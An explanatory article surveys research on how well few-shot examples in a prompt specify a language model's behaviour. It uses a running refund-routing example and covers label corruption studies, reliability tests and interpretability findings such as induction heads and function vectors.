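# How reliably examples in a prompt specify what a language model should do

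## What it means to specify behaviour by example

A user who specifies behaviour by example shows a language model a few worked cases of a task, adds a new case, and expects the model to treat it the same way. People use this method to sort mail, extract dates from contracts or imitate a house style, often because a few good cases are easier to write than a complete rule. But "the same way" can mean several things, and the model may follow a different pattern from the one the user intended.

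### Models, prompts and training

A language model is a program that takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of a word. It calculates these probabilities using a very large set of numbers, called the model's weights. To write a response, the program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the response is complete. The text that a user supplies is called the prompt. Because the program normally picks tokens with some randomness, the same prompt can produce different responses, as OpenAI warns in its guide *prompt engineering*.

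Training sets a model's weights, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes its stages. Developers first train the model to predict text from a very large corpus. This produces a base model, which can continue a document but is not yet very useful for practical tasks. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, using further data such as instructions with good responses and judgements about which responses people prefer. Fine-tuning is any further training that changes the weights, whether developers do it during post-training or a company does it later with its own material.

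A demonstration, or example, is an input placed in the prompt together with the response wanted for it. The query, which follows the demonstrations, is the new input the model must answer. In-context learning is a change in behaviour that the prompt causes without changing the model's weights. Van Duijn and colleagues note that the model does not retain what it learns this way, so the user has to send the demonstrations again with every new query. The model's trained default is what it would have done without the demonstrations.

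Few-shot prompting means putting a handful of demonstrations before the query. It goes back to GPT-3, which Brown, Mann and colleagues presented in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). They typically gave the model 10 to 100 demonstrations of a task, without changing its weights, and treated the prompt as "a form of task specification".

A prompt can also contain an instruction, which states in words what the model should do. Most prompts in practical use describe the task rather than demonstrate it, according to *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (Nguyen, Jiang and Kong, 2026). Demonstrations are still useful where description is awkward. Anthropic counts them among the most reliable ways to steer the format, tone and structure of a response in *Prompting best practices*, its guide for users of its Claude models.

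### From a few cases to a rule

Someone who specifies behaviour by example has a rule in mind for how the model should respond to every input it might meet, but shows it only a finite number of cases. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, similarly describes the user as supplying a pattern that maps some inputs to their outputs. The user relies on the model to infer from these cases how to respond to all other inputs.

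Examples alone do not logically determine the label for a new input. Suppose that only 20 different messages could arrive, and that each must get one of two labels. Six examples settle six of the labels and leave fourteen open, so 2¹⁴ = 16,384 different rules fit the examples perfectly. For any message outside the six, half of those rules give it one label and half give it the other, so the examples by themselves provide no reason to prefer either answer. A language model's preference among the rules comes from its training and from whatever else is in the prompt.

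Nguyen and colleagues work with a Bayesian picture of in-context learning that makes the division of labour explicit. The model begins with a prior, a weighting over the tasks it might be facing, and the demonstrations shift the weights:

P(rule | examples) ∝ P(rule) × P(examples | rule)

If a rule fixes the label of every message, and the choice of messages carries no information of its own, the last term is 1 for every rule that fits the examples and 0 for every other rule. The examples then rule out the rules that don't fit, and the prior alone ranks the rest. In this account, an instruction changes the prior. Real models may or may not work this way, but the account shows that a prompt writer is counting on the model to rank highly the rule that seems natural to a person.

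### The refund desk

A company wants a language model to answer every customer message except refund requests, which should go to a member of staff. The model is to write "person" or "reply" after each message, and ordinary software does the routing. The company puts six labelled messages in the prompt instead of explaining the policy.

| Message | Label |
|---|---|
| The kettle arrived cracked. Could I have my $40 back? | person |
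| You charged me $18 twice and I want one payment returned. | person |
| I am sending back the lamp, please refund the $65. | person |
| What time does your shop close on Sundays? | reply |
| Please change the delivery address on my order. | reply |
| Does the blue jacket come in a larger size? | reply |

All three customers who want a refund happen to mention a sum of money, and none of the others do. A second rule, "send a message to a person if it mentions a sum", therefore fits the six examples in the table as well as the intended one. A feature that fits the examples but isn't part of the intended rule is a shortcut. Two ordinary messages would separate the shortcut from the policy. "The toaster never worked and I want my money back" is a refund request without a sum, and "Is the $30 gift card valid in December?" mentions a sum but doesn't ask for a refund.

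*Cognitive Schemas, Laws and Tasks* (2026) calls a task underdetermined when several incompatible answers satisfy the same constraints, and the company has set such a task. More data would help, such as the toaster message labelled "person", and so would a further constraint, such as a sentence stating the policy. Model suppliers give matching advice. Anthropic tells users to vary their examples enough that Claude does not pick up unintended patterns. For the same reason, Google Cloud's *Include few-shot examples* recommends always including clear instructions with the examples.

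### Four tests of reliability

To find out whether its six examples work, the company could build on existing methods for checking programs from the outside. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) applied two such methods from software engineering to programs that process language. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) drew others from aviation, nuclear power and car manufacture. Adapted to examples in a prompt, these methods give four tests: responsiveness, invariance, robustness and predictability. Below, M(D, x) is the model's answer to the query x after the demonstrations D.

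Responsiveness means that behaviour changes when the meaning of the examples changes. Suppose the company automates its refunds and wants staff to handle changes of address instead. It keeps the six messages and relabels them to match the new policy. The toaster message should now get "reply", and a request to redirect a parcel should get "person". In symbols, if the new demonstrations D′ show a new rule f′, then M(D′, x) should equal f′(x). A model that sends refund requests to a person whatever the labels are would seem to follow the old policy perfectly, because its trained default agrees with that policy. Relabelling would show that the examples were contributing nothing. A new policy as sensible as the old one makes for a cleaner test, because if the new labels go against common sense, a failure may show only that the default is strong. Ribeiro and colleagues apply the same idea to queries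 in what they call a directional expectation test. They add "You are lame." to a customer's message to an airline and check that the program does not rate the message as more positive.

Invariance is the opposite requirement, that behaviour stays the same when only irrelevant details change. If the company shuffles the six messages, changes the kettle to a fan or replaces a colon with an arrow, the answer to the toaster message should not change. *Test It Before You Trust It* (Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues, 2025) gives the general form of such a test as g(P(x)) = P(f(x)), where P is the model, x is the input, f is a change to the input, and g is the change that should follow in the output. For an irrelevant edit, g leaves the output unchanged. The method is useful because the tester can compare the two outputs without knowing the right answer to either input.

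The tester does need to know which details are irrelevant, and only the intended rule determines that. The kettle message is still a refund request without "$40", so removing the amount should not change the model's output, but it will if the model follows the shortcut. A set of edits that covers only typing errors and layout would never expose this fault. Invariance also says little about a model without responsiveness, since a model that writes "reply" after every message passes every invariance test.

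Behaviour specified by example is robust if it holds on new inputs and when other text in the prompt conflicts with the examples. The six examples are short, in English and about one matter each. A real inbox will contain a long complaint that opens with a question about Sunday hours and ends by asking for a refund, a message in Spanish, and refund requests that don't state an amount. A systematic difference like this between the examples and the new inputs is called a distribution shift. Conflicting text may come from a customer, who may write "do not pass this to anyone, just confirm my refund" or paste in false labelled examples. The prompt may also contain an instruction left over from last year for the model to answer everything itself.

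The prompt's author has to decide which of these pressures the examples should resist. They should resist a customer's attempt to change the routing policy, because the customer has no authority to change it, but they should give way to a current instruction from the company, which does have that authority. The author also has to say how far the claim extends, because no one can test every input. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, call this range the operational envelope and include in it the intended users, the kinds of input and the hostile conditions. Rabanser and colleagues leave deliberate attacks out of their measure of robustness, but a company with a public inbox can hardly ignore them.

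Some failures will remain, and predictability means that the author can foresee what kind they will be. Rabanser and colleagues prefer a system that fails in expected ways to one that fails rarely but unpredictably. If the company knows that its model misses refund requests that don't mention a sum, it can search incoming mail for "money back" and send the matches to staff. It can't do this for errors in which it finds no pattern. The model can also help by signalling doubt, for instance with a third label, "unsure", which also sends the message to staff. Pan and colleagues count this kind of handover as reliable behaviour when the system lacks the support for a sound conclusion. It helps only if the model signals doubt on the messages it would otherwise get wrong. A model that relies on the shortcut may well label the toaster message "reply" with full confidence.

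### Average accuracy and the single message

Reports on such a system usually give its average accuracy, the share of a set of queries that it answers correctly. This figure can be high even when the model follows the shortcut instead of the intended rule. In an invented example, 1,000 messages arrive in a month and 100 of them are refund requests, 20 of which name no sum. Of the other 900 messages, 18 do name one. A model that follows the shortcut perfectly gets 20 + 18 = 38 messages wrong, so its accuracy is 96.2%, only 6.2 percentage points higher than that of a model that writes "reply" every time.

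A second model might have the right rule but slip at random 3.8% of the time, whatever the message. Its expected accuracy is also 96.2%, but it gets the message from the customer with the broken toaster right about 96 times in 100, while the first model gets it wrong every time. Rabanser and colleagues make the general point that accuracy does not distinguish predictable failure on particular tasks from random failure at the same rate.

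Repeating each query shows part of the difference. Over five runs, the second model answers a given message correctly every time with probability 0.962⁵, or about 82%. The shortcut model is right all five times on 96.2% of the messages and wrong all five times on the rest. Rabanser and colleagues score this kind of repeatability by computing (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the success rate, and averaging over the tasks. Consistency is valuable, but the shortcut model scores a perfect 1 while following the wrong rule, and the model with the right rule scores about 0.85.

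Reliability on a single query x is the probability r(x) that the model answers x correctly, across repeated runs and irrelevant changes to the prompt. Average accuracy is the mean of r(x) over the messages that arrive, so it can change when the mix of messages changes, even if the model doesn't. For example, if 60 of the 100 refund requests named no sum, the shortcut model would make 78 errors and its accuracy would drop to 92.2%, although it would answer any given message the same way as before.

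The average also counts all errors equally. A gift card question wrongly sent to a clerk takes a minute to handle, but a refund request wrongly given an automatic answer may lose the company a customer. Pan and colleagues therefore ask for a definition of failure, a stated operational envelope, and evidence gathered within that envelope before anyone calls a system reliable. The evidence applies only to the exact prompt and model tested. If the company adds a seventh example or moves to a newer model, it has to repeat whichever tests the change could affect.

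## What models take from examples: format, answer set or rule

The six examples at the refund desk show a model that the messages come from a shop's customers and that a single word, always "person" or "reply", follows each message. They show the refund policy only through which word goes with which message. A model could miss the policy and still route much of the mail correctly, because the two words hint at the task and the model's training supplies a sensible way to do it.

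Researchers test which parts of the examples a model uses by corrupting one part at a time and measuring how much accuracy drops. The table shows how they could do this with the company's prompt.

| Part of the examples | A change that removes it |
|---|---|
| Layout (a message, then a label) | List the messages without labels, or the labels without messages |
| Kind of input | Put sentences from news stories in place of the messages |
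| Label space | Write "river" and "candle" in place of "person" and "reply" |
| Pairing of input with label | Draw each label at random, or swap the two labels throughout |

A small loss suggests that the model did not need the part or could get the same information from elsewhere in the prompt. For example, if the prompt also stated the refund policy in words, spoiling the pairing might do little harm.

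### Random labels

The best-known experiment of this kind is in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022). It compared models' results when the prompt had correctly labelled examples, examples with labels drawn at random from the possible labels, and no examples. It used 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, normally with 16 examples per prompt. It tested six language models, with between 774 million and 175 billion weights, and scored each in two ways, which the paper counts as 12 models. The direct method picks the label that is most probable given the input, according to the model. The channel method picks the label that makes the input most probable.

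Correct examples usually beat no examples by a clear margin, and giving the examples random labels lowered performance by only 0 to 5 percentage points. The average loss was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Because about half of random labels are right by chance when there are two to choose from, Min and colleagues also tested examples in which every label was wrong. In three of the four comparisons they report, these examples kept 92% to 100% of the gain from correct examples. In the fourth, GPT-J, a base model with 6 billion weights, lost nearly 10 points in classification but still did better than with no examples.

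The other parts of the examples mattered more. When Min and colleagues replaced the inputs with sentences from an unrelated collection of text, scores fell by 3 to 16 points in most settings. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points under the direct method, but by only 0 to 2 under the channel method, in which the model never has to produce the label. Examples with only inputs or only labels worked about as well as no examples, or worse. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026) reports a similar result for a newer task, detecting illicit promotion online, where examples without labels did worse than no examples.

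The most extreme result came from MetaICL, a small model with extra training in how to use examples. Under the direct method, it kept 95% of the gain in classification when the examples were unrelated sentences with random labels. Those prompts contained almost nothing of the task except the layout and the list of possible answers. Min and colleagues concluded that the models were mostly recovering an ability they already had. If so, they noted, examples might not be enough to teach a task that training had not covered.

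### The share of the gain due to correct labels

An average over many tasks can hide those where labels matter a great deal. Min and colleagues themselves note a loss of nearly 14 points for GPT-J on one set of financial news. Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022) centred their reply, *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, on this point. On a hate speech dataset, they found that GPT-J's accuracy differed by as much as 80 points between correct and entirely wrong labels.

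To compare tasks, they proposed a ratio. Let C be the accuracy with correct labels, R the accuracy with random labels and N the accuracy with no examples. Then

label effect = (C − R) / (C − N)

The denominator is the gain from having examples, and the numerator is the part of that gain that disappears when the labels are random. Yoo and colleagues limit the ratio to between 0 and 1. Four invented tasks show how it behaves.

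| Invented task | N | R | C | Ratio | After limiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 60% | 80% | 85% | 5/25 = 0.20 | 0.20 |
| A company's own filing codes | 60% | 63% | 85% | 22/25 = 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Capitals of countries | 60% | 50% | 85% | 35/25 = 1.40 | 1 |
| A task where examples distract | 60% | 55% | 58% | 3/(−2) = −1.50 | 0 |

For the film reviews, four fifths of the 25-point gain remains with random labels, so the examples helped mainly in ways that don't depend on correct labels. For the filing codes, nearly all of the gain depends on pairing inputs with the right labels. Limiting the score to between 0 and 1 hides information in the last two rows. Random capitals make the model less accurate than it is with no examples, but the score is still 1. In the bottom row, correct labels beat random ones by 3 points, but the score is 0 because even correct examples did worse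 than none. The ratio is also unstable when C and N are close, so it is best read alongside the three accuracies.

For their other measure, which avoids the division, Yoo and colleagues varied the share of correct labels in the prompt and fitted a straight line to the resulting accuracies. Across 17 datasets in their set-up, accuracy fell by 0.309 points for each percentage point of wrong labels, or about 31 points between all correct and all wrong. The slope for individual datasets ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815.

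Part of the effect arises because some of the datasets contain far more of one label than the other, so spoiling labels also changes how often each label appears. When Yoo and colleagues balanced the examples in such datasets, the average slope was still 0.308 for GPT-J and 0.189 for the larger GPT-NeoX. They also found low slopes on tasks that the models could hardly do. A low slope may therefore mean either that a model can already do the task without correct labels or that it can hardly do the task even with them.

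Newer small models seem to depend on the pairing more than the 2022 averages suggest. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025) tested seven base models with roughly 1 to 1.5 billion weights on 16 of Min and colleagues' datasets. They scored the models by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and counts rare labels as much as common ones. With 16 examples, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 48.6 with correct labels and 38.3 with randomly shuffled ones, compared with 33.8 with no examples. Putting these scores into Yoo and colleagues' formula gives 10.3/14.8, or 0.70.

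The pairing mattered even more in another 17 tasks that ask for a fact or a word form, such as the capital of a country or the plural of a noun. The same model scored 68.0 with correct pairs, 24.8 with no examples and 7.5 with shuffled pairs. Shuffled pairs did worse than no examples for six of the seven models. The number of possible answers helps explain the difference from Min and colleagues' result. A random choice between "positive" and "negative" is right half the time, but a shuffled list of capitals contains hardly any correct pairs.

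### Recognising a task and learning a new one

Both sides of this dispute could be right, but about different abilities. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) separates task recognition from task learning. In task recognition, the model identifies a familiar task from the examples and does it as its training would suggest. In task learning, it learns a new relation between inputs and labels from the examples.

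The distinction has a precise form. If only recognition is at work, then

p(y | x, the pairs) = p(y | x, the inputs, the labels)

where x is the query and y a possible answer. The right-hand side contains the inputs and the labels but no record of which belonged to which. Someone could reshuffle the labels among the examples and the model's answer would stay the same. Task learning is whatever makes the two sides differ.

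Pan, Gao and colleagues measured recognition alone by using random labels. They measured learning by replacing the labels with numbers, letters or symbols and removing any wording that described the task, while keeping the pairing of inputs and labels intact. They reassigned the numbers to labels for each prompt, because even "0" slightly suggests "negative". A model can do well on the learning test only by using the pairs.

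They ran both tests on 16 datasets with three families of models. In the recognition test, the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million weights, was already about 10 points above chance with eight examples, and neither larger models nor longer prompts added much. In the learning test, which used meaningless labels, extra examples helped small models little but helped the largest a lot. With 16 examples, the biggest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with numbers as with the real labels. This is consistent with the results of Min and colleagues, who worked mostly with models of 13 billion weights or fewer, which are less able to learn a new pairing.

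A base model acquires both abilities during its first stage of training. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) tracked the two abilities through that stage in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* and found that the abilities compete. The stronger the competition, the worse the models did with examples in general.

Pan, Gao and colleagues concede that learning from numbered labels may be an advanced form of recognition, in which the model maps the labels back onto concepts it already has. Recognition and learning still lead to different expectations in the refund example. Recognition could be enough for the original policy, because passing refund requests to staff is familiar. If the company relabels the messages so that changes of address go to staff and refunds do not, the model has to learn the new policy from the example pairs.

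### Flipped labels

Flipped labels test whether examples can overcome a trained default, because they consistently support the opposite rule, whereas random labels only remove evidence about the rule. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) flipped the labels in a growing share of the examples, up to all of them, and scored the answers against the true labels. As more labels are flipped, accuracy on a two-label task should fall below 50% if the model follows the examples and stay the same if it keeps to its default.

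When every label in the examples was flipped, small models' accuracy mostly held steady, but the average accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 across the tasks fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. A model that reversed all its answers would have scored 100 − 90.3 = 9.7%, so text-davinci-002 fell 67.8 of the possible 80.6 points, or about 84%. Size did not perfectly predict the drop, since the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion weights, fell to about the level of guessing but not clearly below it.

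Wei and colleagues also compared PaLM, a family of base models from Google, with versions trained further on tasks phrased as instructions. The further training made the models better at learning meaningless labels. With "foo" and "bar" in place of the real words, the smallest model improved by 9.6 points. But the training also made the models worse at following flipped labels. Scored against the original labels, the base models fell as low as 31% accuracy because they often gave the flipped answer, whereas the instruction-trained models never scored below chance. An assistant may therefore learn a new code well from examples but still fail to follow examples that reverse the meaning of a familiar word. This depends on the training, since text-davinci-002 had also been through post-training and could reverse most of its answers.

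Krishna Kumar (2025) reaches a stronger conclusion in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, where he argues that a few examples cannot reverse small models' labels. The study covers eight open models with 1 to 12 billion weights, eight tasks and up to eight examples. Its main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero in every condition.

That zero follows from the definition of the rate, which counts an answer only if it matches both the true label and the inverted one. An answer can match both only if the inversion leaves the label unchanged, and the study's inversions never do. They swap the labels in two-label tasks and move every label on to the next in tasks with three or four. For example, a good review's true label is "POS" and its inverted label is "NEG", so no answer can match both. A model that followed the inverted examples perfectly would also score zero, so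 the rate doesn't measure whether models can follow them.

A more useful figure is the share of answers that match the inverted label. For LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct with eight examples, Krishna Kumar reports 51.6% on IMDB and 52.6% on SST-2, both sets of film reviews. On SST-2, accuracy against the true labels fell from 92.5% with correct examples to 47.4% with inverted ones, about 53% of the drop that a full reversal would produce. The examples clearly had a large effect, but it is impossible to tell from the average whether the model applied the new rule to half the reviews or came close to guessing on all of them, because random guessing would also match about half the inverted labels.

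The results for the other models and tasks are mixed. The base version of the same model matched the inverted label on 62.6% of the SST-2 sentences, 10 points more than the instruction-trained version. This agrees with Wei and colleagues' comparison. Gemma-3-4B matched it on only 18.4%. On news topics, with four labels, LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the shifted label 20.8% of the time and the true one 43.9%. All the prompts also kept an ordinary instruction, such as to classify the sentiment of a review, so following the examples meant going against the instruction as well as the model's default.

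Wang, Tse and Zhu's results at first seem more optimistic for models of this size. Some of their seven models are transformers, the usual design, in which the calculation for a new token can draw directly on all earlier tokens. Others are state-space models, which compress the earlier text into a running summary, and two combine the designs. The researchers changed the labels in 16 tasks according to a fixed mapping, and this time scored the answers against the changed labels. With 32 examples, every model scored between 5.5 and 9.2 points higher than it did without examples.

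However, these models had little initial preference for the true labels. Without examples, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 37.7 against the changed labels and 33.8 against the true ones, and none of the other six scored more than a fraction of a point higher against the true labels. The experiment therefore shows that small models of several designs can learn an unfamiliar pairing, but it doesn't test whether they can give up a strong default, as the film reviews did.

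How hard it is to change a model's default behavior also depends on the kind of change the examples show. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) tests models that accept both pictures and text on pictures that contradict what training would lead a model to expect. Sixteen examples greatly raised the probability of the right answer on these pictures and left it largely unchanged on ordinary ones. The words kept their normal meanings in this test, and the model only had to rely more on the picture. Reversing the meaning of "positive" seems harder. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) found that this took substantially more examples than getting a model to adopt a persona.

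### The label space as a list of permitted answers

The set of labels in the examples can strongly affect a model's answers even when the examples contain no usable rule. Liu (2026, *In-Context Fixation*) gave six base models (0.8 to 8 billion weights) eight examples with the same label, such as "cat", and then a query describing a dog. The models ranked "dog" above "cat" in at most 12% of cases, compared with 51% to 86% when the examples were split equally between the two labels.

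Eight identical labels fit the rule "always write cat", and a careful person might reach the same conclusion, so the models are not necessarily making a mistake. The behavior is still a hazard for a company whose software selects examples automatically, since the software may happen to pick six messages all labeled "reply".

Liu goes further and argues that models treat the labels they have seen as a complete list of permitted answers. In one test the labels were five nonsense words, including "foo" and "vex". Four models put 42% to 67% of their probability on those five words and less than 0.2% on "dog". The figure for "dog" is weaker evidence than it looks. In a related test with four animals, the three models gave the right word a probability of at most 0.2% even without examples, because nothing in the prompt then showed that the answer should be one word.

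The test with four animals gives a better comparison. When the examples included dogs, cats, birds and fish, the three models gave "dog" an average probability of 0.33, 0.56 and 0.82 on queries about dogs. When "dog" never appeared as a label, these fell to 0.04, 0.35 and 0.41. But in two of the models "dog" was still over a hundred times more probable than with no examples. The most likely explanation is that the labels "cat", "bird" and "fish" indicated that the answer should be an animal. This suggests that the labels in the examples strongly influence the models' answers but don't strictly limit them.

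Examples set the form of an answer in a similar way. When the examples were labelled "very positive" and "very negative", the probability that the answer began with "very" was between 0.74 and 0.98, compared with close to zero when the label was just "positive". Liu traces part of the tendency to use the example labels to attention heads, model components that can copy earlier tokens.

These were mostly base models that received plain text. Assistants normally receive a conversation with special markers around each turn. With those markers in place, the gap between one-label and balanced examples shrank to 18 points in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and reversed in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so the size of the effect in a current assistant is hard to guess. If the company wants its model to answer "unsure" about doubtful messages, an easy precaution is to include at least one example with that label.

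### Worked reasoning as a model of layout

An example can also show the steps that lead to an answer. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested whether models learn how to reason from such examples. They used two standard collections of mathematics problems, GSM8K at primary-school level and MATH from high-school competitions. Every prompt, with or without examples, told the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box.

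Worked examples appeared to help on GSM8K because the scoring program took the last number in a response as the answer. Models without examples put their answer in the box as instructed, and the program often misread it. The examples had taught models where to put the answer. Once the researchers corrected the program, prompts without examples did better than all the others.

A test with masked text supports this reading. Using the original scoring program, Cheng and colleagues replaced the questions in the examples with "xxx", then the reasoning as well, and finally the closing phrase "So the answer is". Accuracy fell at each step, but it stayed above the level of a prompt without examples until the closing phrase was masked, so the phrase helped even when the text before it was meaningless.

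Better examples made little difference to strong models. Cheng and colleagues tried several ways of selecting examples, as well as solutions written by two more capable models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Max. These gave better results than the traditional examples, but rarely better than no examples. Replacing half the words in the examples with "XXX" barely reduced Qwen2.5-72B's performance. Weaker or older models, such as LLaMA3.2-1B and LLaMA2-7B, did gain from worked examples after the scoring was corrected. The researchers suggest that newer models have already been trained on so much step-by-step reasoning that a few more examples add nothing.

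The finding covers mathematics, where the task is familiar and the instruction is clear. It may not hold for a company's private procedure, which was not in any model's training data. Examples can also change which problems a model gets right while barely changing its average accuracy. LLaMA3.1-8B got 183 of the 1,319 GSM8K problems wrong without examples and 182 wrong with eight, but only 91 problems were wrong both times. Adding the examples therefore changed whether the model's answer was right on 183 problems.

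### What the laboratories recommend

The model suppliers' advice fits this evidence fairly well. Anthropic recommends examples for format, tone and structure, which models pick up most readily. The rule is harder to convey through examples. Google Cloud recommends including clear instructions alongside them, which means the model doesn't have to infer the rule from the examples alone.

For the refund desk, this suggests using the six example messages to get one-word answers from a fixed list, and adding a sentence that states which messages go to staff. That sentence matters most if the policy is unusual, because the model's training will then help less, and a model that has learned only the layout and the two labels from the examples will route messages by its default.

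## Copying and task inference inside the model

Corrupting the examples shows which parts of them a model's accuracy depends on, but not how the model uses those parts. To study this, researchers record the numbers a model computes as it reads a prompt, change some of them and see how the answer changes. They have found two processes that examples trigger, one that copies text from earlier in the prompt and one that forms a compact representation of the task.

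### Attention

A transformer represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and updates these vectors in a series of layers. Attention heads carry information from one token to another. When a head updates a token, it scores that token and all earlier ones by how well they match a pattern learned in training. It turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, mixes information from the tokens in proportion to their shares, and adds the result to the current token's vector. A head that gives "kettle" a share of 0.9 therefore carries over mostly information from that token. Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, has 32 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,024 heads in all. After the final layer, the last token's vector determines the probabilities for the next token.

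### Induction heads

An induction head continues a sequence that has occurred before. If the prompt contains "A B" and the text has now reached "A" again, the head raises the probability of "B". It relies on another head in an earlier layer, as a text of six unrelated words shows, counting each word as one token:

plum desk nine river plum desk

1. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head adds to each token's vector a record of the token before it. The vector for "nine" now contains a record of "desk".
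2. In the later layer, the induction head compares the final "desk" with these records. The record at "nine" matches, so "nine" gets most of the attention.
3. The head copies information about "nine" into the last vector, which makes "nine" more probable as the next word.

This copying doesn't depend on meaning, so random text is a good way to detect it. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) gave models 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 again. They scored each attention head by how strongly it attended, from each token in the repeat, to the token that had followed it the first time.

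*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) proposed that these heads play a major role in in-context learning generally, in large models as well as small ones. Suppose the company's prompt has six examples, each with "Label:" after the message, followed by "person" in three cases and "reply" in the other three. When the model reaches the seventh "Label:", literal copying would raise the probability of both words by about the same amount. That could explain how a model picks up the label space, but not how it decides which label a new message should get.

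### Moving a task into another prompt

Copying can't solve an antonym prompt such as "hot: cold, big: small, clean:", because "dirty" appears nowhere in it. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) searched for the information that lets a model answer prompts like this and tested whether they could move it.

1. They gave the model many prompts with worked examples of antonyms. They recorded each head's output at the last token, where the model is about to answer, and averaged it over the prompts.
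2. They shuffled the answers among the examples, so that the prompts no longer showed the task. They ran the model on these spoiled prompts, replaced one head's output with its average from the good prompts, and measured how far the probability of the right answer rose.
3. They repeated this for every head and for many tasks, and kept the heads with the largest average effect. In GPT-J they kept 10 of the 448 heads.
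4. They added up the average outputs of those heads on the antonym prompts. The sum is the function vector for antonyms.
5. They gave the model a new word with no examples, and added the function vector to the last token's vector about a third of the way through the layers.

In step 2, the effect of a head is

P(right answer | spoiled prompt, output replaced) − P(right answer | spoiled prompt)

With the function vector in place, the models often did the task without seeing any examples of it. The table shows average accuracy on six short-answer tasks, including antonyms, plurals and capitals.

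| Model | No examples | With the vector | Shuffled examples | With the vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion weights) | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

Todd and colleagues counted only the words that each model got right when given ten proper examples, so the figures measure how much of that ability the vector reproduces. They are higher than accuracy on all words would be. The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. After "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J gave an antonym 0.3% of the time without the vector and 67.7% of the time with it.

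A task vector is similar to a function vector, but researchers take it from a token's whole vector at some layer, without first picking out particular attention heads (*Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, 2026). Picking out heads seems to help, since GPT-J reached only 9.5% accuracy without examples when Todd and colleagues added an average of the whole vector instead.

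### What the task representation contains

A function vector carries information about the relation between input and answer as well as about which answers are likely. Todd and colleagues tested this by first converting the vectors directly into word probabilities. For the capitals vector, the most probable words included "Moscow" and "Bangkok". They then built substitute vectors that produced the same top 100 words with the same probabilities. With the substitutes, accuracy dropped from 83.2% to 58.1% for capitals and from 48.2% to 4.8% for antonyms.

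The vector extracted from a prompt's examples also carries information about their layout. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, extracted vectors for the same relation from open questions and from multiple-choice ones, using models with up to 72 billion weights. The two vectors were nearly orthogonal, with almost no direction in common. In one test, a prompt mixed antonyms with French translations and ended with the word "salty". A vector from open English questions raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points, while one from multiple-choice questions mainly raised the probability of an opening bracket, by 53 points.

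The examples in these experiments seem to have conveyed something like "antonyms, as multiple-choice answers" rather than just the idea of an antonym. Smaller changes did less harm. When Todd and colleagues varied the wording and punctuation around the examples in 20 ways, their vectors still raised GPT-J's accuracy on prompts without examples from 6.2% to 40.0%. Opiełka and colleagues also found heads that represent a relation in much the same way whatever the layout. But those heads' outputs could only strengthen a task the prompt already showed, and had little effect in a prompt without examples.

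In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that a weighted sum of vectors for the individual examples closely matched the function vector of the full prompt. They worked mainly with Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, and extracted each example's vector by blocking the last token's attention to the other examples. The weights depend partly on position, with later examples tending to count for more, and partly on content. If the rule leaves an input unchanged, the example fits "copy the input" equally well, and the relevant heads gave such examples less attention than ones that fitted only the intended rule.

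A model could also label a new input by copying the labels of the most similar examples, without using a rule. In *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers*, Chaudhry and Gadkari (2026) tested this idea on a two-layer transformer trained on artificial data. In one task, the two groups of points had the same centre and differed only in how widely they spread. The model classified 83% of new points correctly, compared with 84% for the best possible method, and its outputs correlated only weakly with a similarity-weighted average of the examples' labels. They caution that large language models may work differently.

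### How much each process contributes

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with the heads that carry function vectors in 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion weights. They switched off between 1% and 20% of the heads by replacing each one's output with its average, and measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples each. Switching off the function-vector heads reduced accuracy much more than switching off the induction heads, and the difference grew with model size.

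Removing induction heads initially lowered accuracy somewhat, but a few of these heads also act as function-vector heads. When Yin and Steinhardt kept the main function-vector heads in place, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion weights had about as little effect as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the main induction heads still lowered accuracy greatly. In the smallest model, the two kinds mattered about equally, which may be one reason why researchers who first studied small models considered induction heads so important.

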